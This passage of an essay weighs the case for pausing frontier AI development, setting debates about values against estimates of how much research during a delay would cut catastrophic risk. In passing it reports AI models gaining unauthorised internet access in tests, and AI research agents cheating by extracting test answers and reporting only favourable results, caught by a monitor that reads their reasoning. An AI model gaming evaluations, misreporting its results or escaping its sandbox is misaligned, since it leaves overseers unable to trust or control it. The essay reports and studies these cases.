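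Even if escapes really fell, we would not know how far the probability of catastrophe had fallen. Blocking access to a DNS resolver closes one route to the internet but does not change what a model tries to do. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access during tests, because someone had accidentally given them an internet connection. Engineers can correct mistakes like these in days. Making a model that would not misuse the connection is a different problem, and an eleven-day pause is little guide to how long that would take. The 35-second figure measures how quickly OpenAI can stop a job after someone orders a halt, not whether anyone would recognise the danger in time to give the order.

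OpenAI does not claim that its sandboxes are impossible to breach. During the September pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to document the safety of any major reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally they would produce a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about how risky a system is, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity that makes such rigour difficult.

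A pause can be worthwhile even when its benefit is too small to measure. Suppose a two-week pause delays the launch of superintelligence by two weeks. For someone who puts the risk at 20 percent and counts only the deaths of existing people, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by 0.02 percentage points, or one chance in 5,000. Counting incidents could not confirm or rule out a reduction that small.

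### Two pauses in biology, and one that never happened

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. They worried that the experiments might create bacteria with new resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where scientists agreed to match laboratory precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. For some work they would also use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

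The scientists used those seven months to agree on rules, and much of the evidence about the danger came after work resumed. In 1979, for example, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus were far less infectious in mice than the virus itself. Opponents of an AI pause can cite this as support for Belrose's view that researchers learn by working with the real thing. Supporters can reply that the researchers ran the test under strict containment rules, which the pause had given scientists time to write.

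The US government imposed a longer pause in October 2014, when it stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more contagious or more harmful in mammals. It used the time to hold public meetings, commission a study of risks and benefits, and design a new review process for funding proposals. Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that carried out the study, mostly compared the modified viruses with natural ones. It had too little data on laboratory accidents to estimate the absolute probability of a disaster. The pause ended in December 2017 without a measured reduction in risk.

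Both pauses covered a narrow group of experiments that scientists could list in advance, while most other biology continued. Few companies had money at stake in recombinant DNA in 1974, whereas AI developers would be pausing their main product. An AI model may also behave better when it recognises a test, which a bacterium cannot do. The two cases show that researchers can stop and restart under stricter rules, but they provide no value of r for AI.

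The best-known proposal for an AI pause provides no evidence about r either. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months and to use the time to develop shared safety rules. The major developers did not stop. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company in July. Because the pause never took place, there has been no test of the claims people sometimes make that it was unnecessary, since no catastrophe followed, or that it would have prevented the incidents of 2026.

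### How fast AI agents correct known faults

There is better evidence about the speed of safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports how well AI agents could do part of this work. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train ten faults out of small open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Existing benchmarks measured all ten faults, which included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth) and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success without doing what the user wants).

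Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor and used the score to plan its next attempt. For each benchmark, the score was

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

If a model answered honestly 40 percent of the time and training raised this to 91 percent, the method closed 85 percent of the gap to 100 percent. The agents had to improve scores on three to five benchmarks together, and a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero overall. The evaluators rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

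The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. This supports the usual worry that researchers can improve a score without correcting the underlying fault, although using several benchmarks reduced the problem.

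Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and the humans 20 percent. The comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because the human figure is an average over ideas that the researchers could not test or revise, while each of the agents' results is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Claude's best method on deception did only 20 percent better than the best human idea. The difference in cost may matter more for the speed of research, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150.

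Anthropic also tried the approach on a much stronger model. It gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 methods and closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus 4.8. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes each generation of AI can help align the next, at least for faults people already know how to measure.

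The agents sometimes cheated, for instance by extracting test answers or reporting only favourable results. A monitoring model found such attempts in 39 of about 1,600 records of their work. Anthropic thinks it caught most of them because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal misbehaviour in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a related difficulty in three projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact. Each produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes full of jargon, and researchers who read the records often formed mistaken impressions.

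### Research that no benchmark can score

Much of alignment research has no benchmark, so someone has to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, and flawed human judgement could miss an AI agent's mistakes. Chen and colleagues chose measurable faults partly to avoid this problem, because a benchmark score would show whether a correction worked.

It would also be hard to test how well an AI model judges research. Suppose a model compared 100 pairs of safety proposals and agreed with experts about which was better in 60 of them. A model that guessed would do at least that well about 3 percent of the time, and the best of several guessing models would do so more often. Experts may also disagree with one another, so a low score could reflect unreliable labels as well as poor judgement.

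The goals of interpretability research also vary widely in difficulty. Detectors like OpenAI's can flag suspicious activity inside a model without explaining how the model works. Explaining a model completely would be far more ambitious.

This difference bears on r because researchers may choose projects partly by how much time they expect to have. A team that expected ten more years before superintelligence might keep working towards a full explanation. Researchers may therefore be able to achieve more in a long pause than their progress while companies race would suggest. They could also achieve less, if they have already solved the easiest problems.

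People must eventually combine this research into an estimate of whether the next system is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents could make this estimate catastrophically wrong without intending to deceive anyone. A forum version of the paper explains that the studies may share assumptions and the agents may share training, so their mistakes will tend to coincide. Suppose five studies each have a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous fault. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it only once in 100,000 cases. If they all rely on a method that misses the same faults each time, all five will miss it in 10 percent of cases. A year in which agents produced hundreds of such studies could make developers much more confident without making the launch much safer.

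### From a corrected fault to a lower risk of catastrophe

A percentage of a benchmark gap is not a percentage of the risk of catastrophe. To convert one into the other, a person has to judge how much of the danger comes from faults that benchmarks can measure. They must also judge how much of the improvement would carry over to a superintelligent system in the real world. A rough formula is

fall in risk = current risk × measurable share × carry-over × gap closed.

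Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both put the current risk at 20 percent and expect researchers to close 85 percent of the gap on every benchmark. The optimist thinks that half the danger comes from measurable faults and that half the improvement would carry over, so the risk would fall by 4.25 percentage points. The pessimist puts both figures at a tenth, so the risk would fall by only 0.17 points. If the improvement required a year's delay and both counted only the deaths of existing people, the risk would have to fall by 0.6 points to justify waiting. The optimist should therefore wait and the pessimist should proceed, although they have the same values and accept the same experimental results.

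The optimist might still oppose a pause. If agents can correct a fault in 60 hours, developers could fix it before the planned launch date. A delay improves safety only through improvements that would otherwise come too late. Someone impressed by the August study might therefore want a few weeks between finishing a system and releasing it, but see no reason to wait a year.

The pessimist doesn't have to favour proceeding either. They might take the agents' cheating, and the lack of benchmarks for much of alignment research, as evidence that alignment needs decades of slow human work, and so support a very long pause. Another pessimist might conclude from the same facts that researchers would waste the time. People can likewise read OpenAI's September incident as evidence that developers need longer to secure their systems, or that they discover weaknesses only by running strong models.

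Anthropic did not test whether its agents' improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Such a test could narrow these disagreements. The pessimist would have reason to raise the carry-over figure from a tenth if the improvements survived, and the optimist would have reason to lower it from a half if they disappeared.

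## Recorded disputes in which values and beliefs about delay were confused

The optimist and the pessimist are invented, but people have had much the same argument in public. Some gave numbers, though these are rough because they come from forum comments. To find out what such a dispute is about, we can replace one person's estimate of the safety return to delay with the other's, keep their values the same, and see whether their verdict changes. We can then do the same with the break-even reduction.

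### A bar that both sides accepted

Tabarrok (2024) argued in the LessWrong post *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that governments are badly placed to deal with existential risk. In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, argued with Matthew Barnett, a writer who favours faster AI development.

Barnett began with values. He wrote that the difference between a 10 percent and an 80 percent risk matters a lot to people like him, who give substantial moral weight to the current generation, because rules that delay AI could cause family and friends to die early. He said he had no strong urge to sacrifice everyone he loved for "slightly increasing (in my view)" the chance that the human species survives. The quoted words are a factual estimate inside a moral statement. Someone who loved their family just as much, but thought delay would greatly increase the chance of survival, would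 want the delay for the family's sake.

Kokotajlo thought that, but he first objected to what he took to be a swipe at longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. They compared numbers only after Barnett replied that he was a longtermist himself. Kokotajlo guessed that a one-year pause around the arrival of human-level AI would improve the odds by at least ten percentage points, enough to justify it even for the sake of an elderly relative with cancer. He also thought that year would provide about half the benefit of a ten-year pause.

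Barnett put the total risk at not much above 10 percent, so he found it hard to see how any measure could reduce it by ten percentage points. For a one-year pause, he set the threshold at a reduction of about 0.7 percentage points, matching the world's yearly death rate before the pandemic. He found it plausible that a pause could exceed this threshold, but he was sceptical of the mechanisms people had proposed. Kokotajlo agreed that 0.7 was the right threshold for people who mostly want to help those now alive.

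If Barnett adopted Kokotajlo's estimate and kept his own values, he should want the pause, because ten points is 14 times the 0.7 points he requires. If Kokotajlo came to expect only 0.3 points, his argument about the elderly relative would fail. He might still want the pause for the sake of future generations, since he had accepted 0.7 as the threshold for a certain kind of person and had not given his own. Values could therefore decide whether to support a pause if a year of delay removed a few tenths of a point of risk, but not if it removed ten points, so this disagreement was almost purely about beliefs.

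Barnett's 10 percent risk limits how much a pause could achieve, but it is no reason to expect a year of delay to reduce the risk by less than 0.7 percentage points. The delay would meet his threshold if it removed a fourteenth of the risk. Another commenter pointed out that he should have used the risk if someone builds powerful AI. The overall risk is lower because it includes the chance that nobody does. If Barnett thought powerful AI had an 80 percent chance of arriving, his 10 percent would become 12.5 percent, and removing about an eighteenth of it would be enough.

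Kokotajlo then asked which mechanisms Barnett had in mind and why he doubted them. Barnett did not answer, although his doubts about those mechanisms were the main reason their verdicts differed.

The comments under Tabarrok's post include a second, shorter misunderstanding. A commenter called Rudi C wrote that human extinction would be better than a stagnant totalitarian state, and that the people pushing for totalitarianism had never lived under it. Wei Dai replied that he arguably had, and that his parents definitely had. He expected advanced AI to make totalitarianism more likely, and he supported a pause partly to gain time to prevent that. Both feared totalitarianism, but they disagreed about whether a pause would make it more likely.

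Rudi C then gave a factual reason for his fear. He expected governments to restrain some developers and let centralised powers continue in secret. Kokotajlo answered that most supporters of a pause wanted it to bind the leading companies, and he shared the worry that the rules then under discussion would not bind them. Once they had described the pauses they had in mind, they had less to disagree about.

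### Common-sense values and a five-year pause

In 2025 Barnett had a longer argument with Ryan Greenblatt. Barnett again opened with values, writing that saving billions of lives was worth a tiny increase in existential risk. He thought this seemed unreasonable only to people who consider existential risk many orders of magnitude more important than anything else. Greenblatt replied that supporters of a pause did not think its effect would be tiny, and that a well-timed pause of five years or less might cut the risk in half.

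Barnett then wrote that his "core disagreement" with Greenblatt was probably factual, because he doubted that even a long and well-timed delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount. He was right, but they spent much of the exchange instead on how much risk a year of delay must remove to satisfy common-sense morality. Greenblatt thought the threshold was closer to 0.1 percentage points, and Barnett thought it was closer to 1.

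Greenblatt argued that most people care more about their children growing up than about old people escaping death from ageing. Barnett cited people's behaviour as evidence, noting that they spend heavily on health care and very little on preventing extinction, while governments run up debts and birth rates fall. Greenblatt answered that by this standard people hardly care about ageing either, since they spend so little on research to stop it. He suggested starting from the death rate of Americans in their thirties, about 0.25 percent a year, and halving it to allow for the extra weight people give to children. Barnett replied that a lot of ordinary medicine and campaigns against smoking also slow ageing, though they aren't described that way. Greenblatt mostly agreed and revised his view partway towards Barnett's.

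This made little difference by Greenblatt's own figures. He thinks a takeover is about 30 percent likely and guesses that it would kill half of humanity on average. Because it might also leave the survivors badly off, he counts it as equivalent to the deaths of three fifths of the people now alive. The expected loss is therefore equivalent to 18 percent of humanity. Halving it with a five-year pause would save 9 percentage points, or 1.8 for each year of delay.

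| Share of the expected loss that five years would remove | Saved per year of delay | Verdict at a bar of 0.1 | Verdict at a bar of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A half (Greenblatt's estimate) | 1.8 points | Delay | Delay |
| About a seventh | 0.5 points | Delay | Proceed |
| About a seventieth | 0.05 points | Proceed | Proceed |

Barnett gave no figure for "tiny", so the last row uses an illustrative one. The choice between the two bars changes the verdict in the middle row, which neither of them was defending. Greenblatt, who wanted the pause, and Barnett, who opposed it, could each have accepted the other's bar without changing position.

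They were also close on the chance of extinction. Barnett put it at 4 percent, and Greenblatt put the chance that AI would directly cause it within 30 years at about 6 percent. If Barnett had kept his 4 percent but believed that a five-year pause would halve it, the pause would have removed 0.4 percentage points of risk a year, and the verdict would have depended on which of them was right about common-sense morality. Settling that question was not worthwhile unless he first changed his mind about what research could achieve during a pause.

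Barnett's doubt about research rested on the same argument about lost feedback that Belrose had made in 2023. Greenblatt replied that a fast takeoff would itself disrupt that feedback. He proposed slowing down only enough to leave about two and a half years between AI that can automate AI research and AI that is vastly better than people. If Barnett was right that this transition would take longer anyway, the rule would cause no delay, so two people who disagree about the speed of takeoff could both support it.

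Barnett and Greenblatt's fears about power followed the same pattern as Rudi C's exchange with Wei Dai. Barnett worried that any body strong enough to enforce a pause would make the world less free. Greenblatt expected a slowdown to spread power more widely, because in a fast takeoff a few people could gain control before anyone else could react.

A third participant thought even 0.1 percent was too permissive. This person wrote that no government would knowingly accept that risk of extinction to get advanced AI one year sooner, and that 0.01 percent was nearer to what society would endorse. At 0.01 percent, even the last row of the table favours delay. Greenblatt replied that governments do seem to accept large nuclear risks that they could reduce at some cost. He added that people may react differently to speeding AI up by a year and to refusing to slow it down by a year, although the two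 trades are equivalent. Measurements of the public's break-even reduction may therefore depend on how the question is framed.

Concern for the distant future does not always favour waiting. One participant asked whether a pause would be worthwhile if it only postponed the same catastrophe by five years. Greenblatt guessed that if delay never reduced the risk, a common-sense concern for existing people would rule out launching at all once the expected death toll reached somewhere between 5 and 20 percent. He cares mostly about the long-run future, and would broadly prefer not to delay in that case.

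Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, bases the case for speed largely on its benefits to billions of people alive today, such as faster medical progress and greater prosperity. Those values alone don't lead to his conclusion. Someone who shared them but accepted Greenblatt's estimates would expect each year of a five-year pause to save 1.8 percent of humanity and lose about 0.7 percent to ordinary deaths, and so should want the pause for the sake of the same people.

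### Whether a 1 percent bar leads to extinction

In another 2025 discussion, a commenter considered people who would slow AI down only if each year of delay removed more than one percentage point of extinction risk. The commenter wrote that anyone who followed this rule consistently would probably cause human extinction within 100 years, because they would accept at least a 1 percent chance of death every year in exchange for speed.

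Under the rule, a person who refuses a year of delay gives up at most a 1-point reduction in risk, but the commenter treated 1 point as the minimum. A 1 percent risk every year does add up to a 63 percent risk over a century, but each refusal adds only the risk that the year of delay would have removed. If that is a tenth of a point, a hundred refusals add up to a risk of about 10 percent, and if it is a hundredth of a point, the total is 1 percent. For extinction to become more likely than not, each of the hundred years would have to be able to remove about 0.7 points.

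There would not be a hundred refusals either. Greenblatt pointed out that he did not expect many further trades of this kind once people had built superintelligence. Suppose the risk is 20 percent today and each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Someone who would delay a year only if it removed at least 1 percentage point of risk would wait seven years, until another year would remove less than that. They would then launch, accepting a total risk of 9.6 percent.

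The commenter's conclusion holds for someone who thinks the danger is very high and falls very slowly. If the risk were 60 percent and fell by 0.9 points a year, a person with a 1-point bar would launch at once, even though waiting 67 years would eliminate the danger. The commenter put the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone at well over 50 percent. People who accept a 1-point bar may put it at 5 percent, in which case, by their own estimate, their rule cannot cause more than a 5 percent chance of extinction. The commenter found their rule monstrous because he had combined their values with his own beliefs about the risk.

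This quarrel was still partly about values. Most people alive today would not survive a 67-year wait, so someone who counted only existing people might reasonably launch even at 60 percent, which would appall someone who cared about later generations.

Greenblatt thought the 1-point bar mattered much less in practice than the commenter supposed. Given his beliefs about the risk, even that bar would probably justify about ten years of delay before anyone built wildly superhuman AI. Developers could use the time to work with closely controlled AI systems no more capable than the best human experts, and perhaps reduce deaths from disease. The bar would also justify enormous spending on safety that caused hardly any delay. He thought there was about a 7 percent chance that the world would do nearly as much as the bar would justify. If he is right, people who argue for a stricter bar are arguing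 about measures that the world will probably never take.

He conceded that the bar rules out the very long pauses often discussed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, and that it changes which policies are best. A pause cannot remove more risk than there is. Someone who starts at 30 percent risk and requires each year of delay to remove one percentage point can never justify a pause of more than 30 years, however good the research. With a bar of 0.1 points per year, the limit is 300 years. Two people with these different bars could agree completely about research and both support a 10-year pause, but disagree about a 50-year one.

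The commenter's own position was also misread. He had been working out what would follow if nobody cared about future people, and another participant asked him why any sane person would take that view. He answered that he did not hold it or think it reasonable. He said that without any concern for the future, he would probably still favour slowing AI somewhat, but less forcefully, and he would oppose some of the measures he now supports.

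The same participant suggested that the roughly $200 billion a year companies spend on AI would do more for longevity if it went directly to medical research. The commenter thought AI was the better investment. Their disagreement is also about facts, and it affects the break-even reduction. If medical research could halve the death rate during a pause, the break-even reduction for people who count only existing lives would fall from about 0.7 percentage points a year to 0.35.

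### When the bar is so low that research hardly matters

People can also make the opposite mistake and argue about research when their values already settle whether to delay. Greenblatt said that if the only harm of delay were the deaths of existing people, he personally would accept a year's delay to reduce risk by 0.002 percentage points. By that standard, someone who expects a year to remove 5 points of risk and someone who expects it to remove 0.05 should both want to wait, though one thinks research is a hundred times as productive as the other does. Persuading either of them to adopt the other's estimate wouldn't change that conclusion; only evidence that delay achieves practically nothing, or makes matters worse, could.

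Greenblatt's bar rises to about 0.1 points once he allows for the chance that war, a pandemic or a change of government disrupts the world during the wait, so the difference between 5 points and 0.05 points matters again. Research productivity is therefore irrelevant only to people who hold an impersonal view and also think waiting is fairly safe.

In a 2025 essay addressed to effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, Barnett set out what he called the standard case for delay. Its first step is a value judgement that even a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth far more than reaching a good future slightly sooner. Its second step is that delay gives researchers time to reduce the risk from AI. Barnett's main argument attacked the first step and did not contest the second.

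Barnett argued that an asteroid that destroyed all complex life would end civilisation, but AI systems that replaced humanity might continue it. They could spread through the universe and live lives with moral value. A utilitarian who gives equal weight to all sentient beings should therefore not treat human extinction as the loss of everything. He concluded that the standard case rests on a preference for the human species. He compared an AI takeover to each human generation dying and giving way to the next, though he still thought a takeover would be terrible for the people alive at the time.

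How much this raises the bar depends on how an AI civilisation would compare with a human one. Call its value v, as a fraction of the value of a human future. Take someone with a break-even reduction of 0.002 points who thinks an AI civilisation would be worthless, so that v is zero. If they came to think otherwise, they would lose only 1 − v of the future in a takeover, and their bar would become

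0.002 / (1 − v).

The bar is 0.02 points at a v of 0.9 and 0.2 points at 0.99. The long-run future stops affecting the calculation only when v is 1. Then only the lives of existing people count, and the bar is about 0.7 points. Barnett's argument therefore changes few verdicts unless it shows that the two futures are almost exactly equal in expected value. He said that an AI civilisation might be much better or much worse than a human one, and that people should suspend judgement because there is so little evidence. For someone who has to decide, that amounts to setting v at 1 on average.

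One critic wrote that Barnett had simply assumed that the two were comparable and then asked everyone else to disprove it. Another argued that future humans will share most of our values, because they inherit our genes and culture, and that AI systems probably will not. Barnett replied that AI systems will learn from human data and that "our values" might mean those of one person, of everyone now alive, or of the whole species over time.

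After several rounds, Barnett and one of his critics agreed that they differed mainly in what they ultimately cared about. They were right, and benchmarks of alignment research would not have resolved their disagreement. But part of it was factual, because v also depends on whether AI systems would be conscious and what they would want.

Another argument under the same essay did depend on research. Barnett had claimed that, for people alive today, there were strong reasons to speed up AI unless extinction was very likely. A commenter objected that this was true only if the risk was very low or slowing down barely reduced it, and disagreed with both assumptions.

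Barnett answered with an example based on a low estimate of the risk that the commenter had published three years earlier. If AI carried a 2 percent risk and a ten-year pause halved it, the pause would save 1 percent of humanity. But about 68 million people would die each year during the pause, or 8.3 percent of humanity over the decade, and he assumed that advanced medicine could have saved them. The commenter accepted the arithmetic and agreed that a pause would do more harm than good if it reduced the risk by less than about 1 point a year and future lives were given no weight. However, the commenter said the old figure was a lower bound, chosen because it was easy to defend, and expected a reduction of "notably higher than 1%/year".

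On the narrower question, the two required nearly the same reduction in risk to justify a year of delay. In Barnett's example, a year of delay lowered risk by a tenth of a percentage point, while the commenter expected more than ten times as much. Their disagreement on this question was therefore about beliefs, although the essay they were discussing was about the moral status of the human species.

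Barnett and the commenter almost immediately stopped distinguishing values from beliefs. The commenter, who was in his mid-twenties, said that slowing AI down was worthwhile for him personally because he was unlikely to die of natural causes in the next 20 years. Barnett replied that a typical American man of 25 has a 4.3 percent chance of dying before 45, which was about the same as Barnett's estimate of the chance of being killed by AI over the next 20 years. He concluded that a pause still did not look worthwhile from a selfish point of view.

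That comparison is between two levels of risk, and neither number measures how much a year of delay would change the risk. Spread over 20 years, 4.3 percent comes to about 0.2 percent a year. On selfish grounds, a year's delay would be worthwhile for such a man if it reduced AI risk by about 0.2 percentage points, or a twentieth of Barnett's 4 percent. They did not discuss whether research could do that. The commenter said that the debate felt slippery and that "it's not clear what exactly my cruxes are".

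Barnett's essay contains a similar mistake. He wrote that delay would be rational for someone who thought extinction highly probable, while people who put the risk below about 15 percent would do better to accelerate. But if the risk were 14 percent, a year of research that removed a tenth of it would lower it by 1.4 percentage points, twice the threshold he had accepted in 2024.

In the comments he also tried to test directly whether people care about the species. In one scenario, everyone now alive enjoys 100 years of utopia, then dies painlessly, and a race of sentient aliens inherits the world. In the other, everyone has two hellish years and a painful death, and a new population of humans takes over. He expected most people to prefer the first. The example usefully leaves out safety research, so different beliefs about it could not explain different answers. But the first scenario is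 so much better for existing people that choosing it shows only that they would not sacrifice an enormous amount to preserve the species. They might still accept a year's delay to reduce the risk by a tenth of a percentage point.

### Objections to the values in Bostrom's paper

When Bostrom's paper on timing appeared in February 2026, most of the criticism concerned whose interests he had counted. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, a long-standing admirer of Bostrom, was appalled. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that the paper considers only people alive today, and that it measures their welfare but mostly ignores their other preferences, such as his own wish that humanity should continue. He also thinks that nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he finds it "shockingly elitist" that the paper does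 not mention consent.

These objections are about values, and they would stand whatever the rate of safety progress. Häggström lists that rate among the calculation's assumptions but does not dispute it, even though his most striking example depends on it. He says that the paper sometimes recommends launching immediately at a 95 percent risk of catastrophe. Bostrom's basic model recommends this only if safety research makes no progress. If research removed 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, the same model would recommend waiting 15.5 years and launching at a risk of about 19 percent. Häggström would presumably still reject that launch.

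Häggström, who is 58, also writes that the race to superintelligence affects his own chances of living to 65. He might therefore oppose haste even if he counted only existing people. He does not say how much safer a year of delay would make the launch, so his essay does not show whether he and Bostrom also disagree about that.

On LessWrong, one critic compared the person-affecting view to that of a sociopath prepared to kill anyone who stood in the way of a goal, and said that the choice of ethical framework "trivially overdetermines the answer". A simple check of this claim is to hold the starting risk at 50 percent and vary both the values and the rate of research. The middle column of the table gives the delays from Bostrom's basic model. The last column uses Binder's model for someone who cares only about humanity's long-run survival and thinks other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance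 of destroying humanity each year.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best delay for existing people | Best delay for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | None |
| 1% | None | 170 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 8.4 years |

The critic is right about the second row, where changing only the values changes the recommendation from an immediate launch to a 170-year wait. In the first row, the values make no difference. In the last two, people with either set of values should support a three-year pause, and would begin to disagree only when the pause should end under the existing-people view. The ethics are the same throughout the middle column, yet the recommended delay ranges from none to more than nine years.

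Bostrom had warned at the top of his post that the paper left out important considerations, and that he had set aside a planned analysis from the impersonal perspective because the text was already long. In the comments he said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible view. The critic doubted this and offered to bet that Bostrom thought the view should carry a lot of weight. Häggström also treated the choice of topic as evidence of Bostrom's priorities. That choice is weak evidence, because Bostrom had worked out the consequences of almost the opposite assumption in *Astronomical Waste*.

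Another commenter tried to show that the values built into the model were unacceptable by changing the example. Suppose a launch leaves a 32 percent chance that everyone dies. A model that counts only the average lifespan of existing people would rate that launch the same as killing 32 percent of humanity for certain and giving the rest very long lives. Most people would call the second option mass murder, and the commenter argued that the original gamble is even worse, since it might leave nobody to carry on. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing technological progress is not, even if the numbers are identical, and that some people would also object to such an unequal outcome.

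The objection is to the values, but its force depends partly on a belief about how quickly research reduces risk. The 32 percent figure comes from a starting risk of 50 percent and research that removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year. If research removed half the remaining risk each year, the risk at launch in the same model would be about 3 percent.

### Objections to its facts

Other readers accepted the focus on existing people, at least for the sake of argument, but questioned how much waiting would harm them. One complained that Bostrom's paper gave no probability that ordinary medical research would greatly extend life before superintelligence arrived. The paper does allow for this possibility. If people could foresee that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, waiting 50 years would carry the same risk of death as waiting less than ten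 years does at present. But the critic wanted to know how likely this was, because a good chance of such a breakthrough would lower the break-even reduction even for someone who shared Bostrom's values.

Several readers asked about cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them. If it worked, a death during a pause might not be final. Kokotajlo and Greenblatt had touched on this in 2024, and Greenblatt thought there was no cheap way to persuade more than 1 percent of people to use it. With 1 percent enrolled, even perfect cryonics would lower the bar only from 0.7 points to 0.693. Bostrom replied that hardly anyone signs up.

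Some objections concerned how bad a failed launch would be. One commenter thought it more likely that a few powerful people would align superintelligence with themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude, an outcome worse than death for many. Someone who believed this would accept a year's delay for a smaller reduction in risk, because each percentage point of risk would mean a greater loss.

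Very few readers challenged the assumed rates of safety progress. One came close by criticizing Bostrom's list of ways a pause might go wrong. This reader wrote that the fear of a pause coming too early to be useful might have been justified in 2023 but was unlikely to apply in 2026. That is a claim about how much a delay would improve safety, and it would matter to people on either side of the ethical argument.

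Another reader thought the results were roughly correct for someone with selfish preferences, and added that concern for children and later generations would change them dramatically. But for this reader's own estimates of the danger and the rate of progress, the model's tables show a long pause to be best "even just selfishly".

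## Surveys and experiments on how people explain disagreement

People who argue on a forum can press each other for numerical estimates. Pollsters have collected far more opinions about the pace of AI, but they mostly haven't collected the estimates behind those opinions.

### What the public wants

In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults, 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly in the US, a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Seven months earlier, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63 percent thought the pace was too fast, 19 percent were content with it, 2 percent wanted it faster and 16 percent were unsure.

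People who think AI is moving too fast don't always want a pause, and their reasons may have nothing to do with catastrophe. Someone who wants slower AI to keep a job, for example, doesn't need an opinion about alignment research. Eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers, and as many wanted it to keep AI under human control. Most of those who answered Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) expected AI to put their personal information at risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they worry about jobs as well as about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

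The answers also depend on the alternatives that pollsters offer. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach that manages the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Each option combined a pace with a reason, so a voter who thought that going carefully would also keep the US ahead could express only half of that view.

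In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about advanced AI, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between competing policies, deliberately varying the alternatives. Its *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative, and that the option of no regulation always lost. The fuller *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) concludes that most voters want safe deployment and neither a ban nor a free-for-all. A poll offering only those two extremes would therefore have counted many supporters of safety standards as supporters of a ban.

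The poll that comes closest to asking about delay is by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which took a side in the debate when it published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Nearly three quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and only 5 percent wanted it developed as quickly as possible. Asked about AI at the level of a human expert, 17 percent said nobody should ever develop it, and 40 percent wanted development halted until such AI was proven controllable and safe.

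That 40 percent set a condition but no date. Some of them may think researchers could produce the proof within a year. Others may think it would take a century, or that it is impossible, in which case the halt they support is a permanent ban. They could all have the same standard of safety.

None of these results includes an estimate of how much a delay would reduce the risk, so nobody can tell from them whether values or beliefs explain the disagreement. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 54 percent of Republicans. The two parties are known to differ in their values, which could explain the gap, but they may also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whether companies would spend extra time on safety, or how soon China would catch up. Two voters can also give the same answer for very different reasons, as Ben and Cleo did when they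 rejected an immediate launch.

### What researchers want

Surveys of AI researchers have the same gap, although one of them set aside the possibility that a change in speed would affect some projects more than others. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the results, includes a question about what rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. Respondents had to assume that "any change in speed affects all projects equally".

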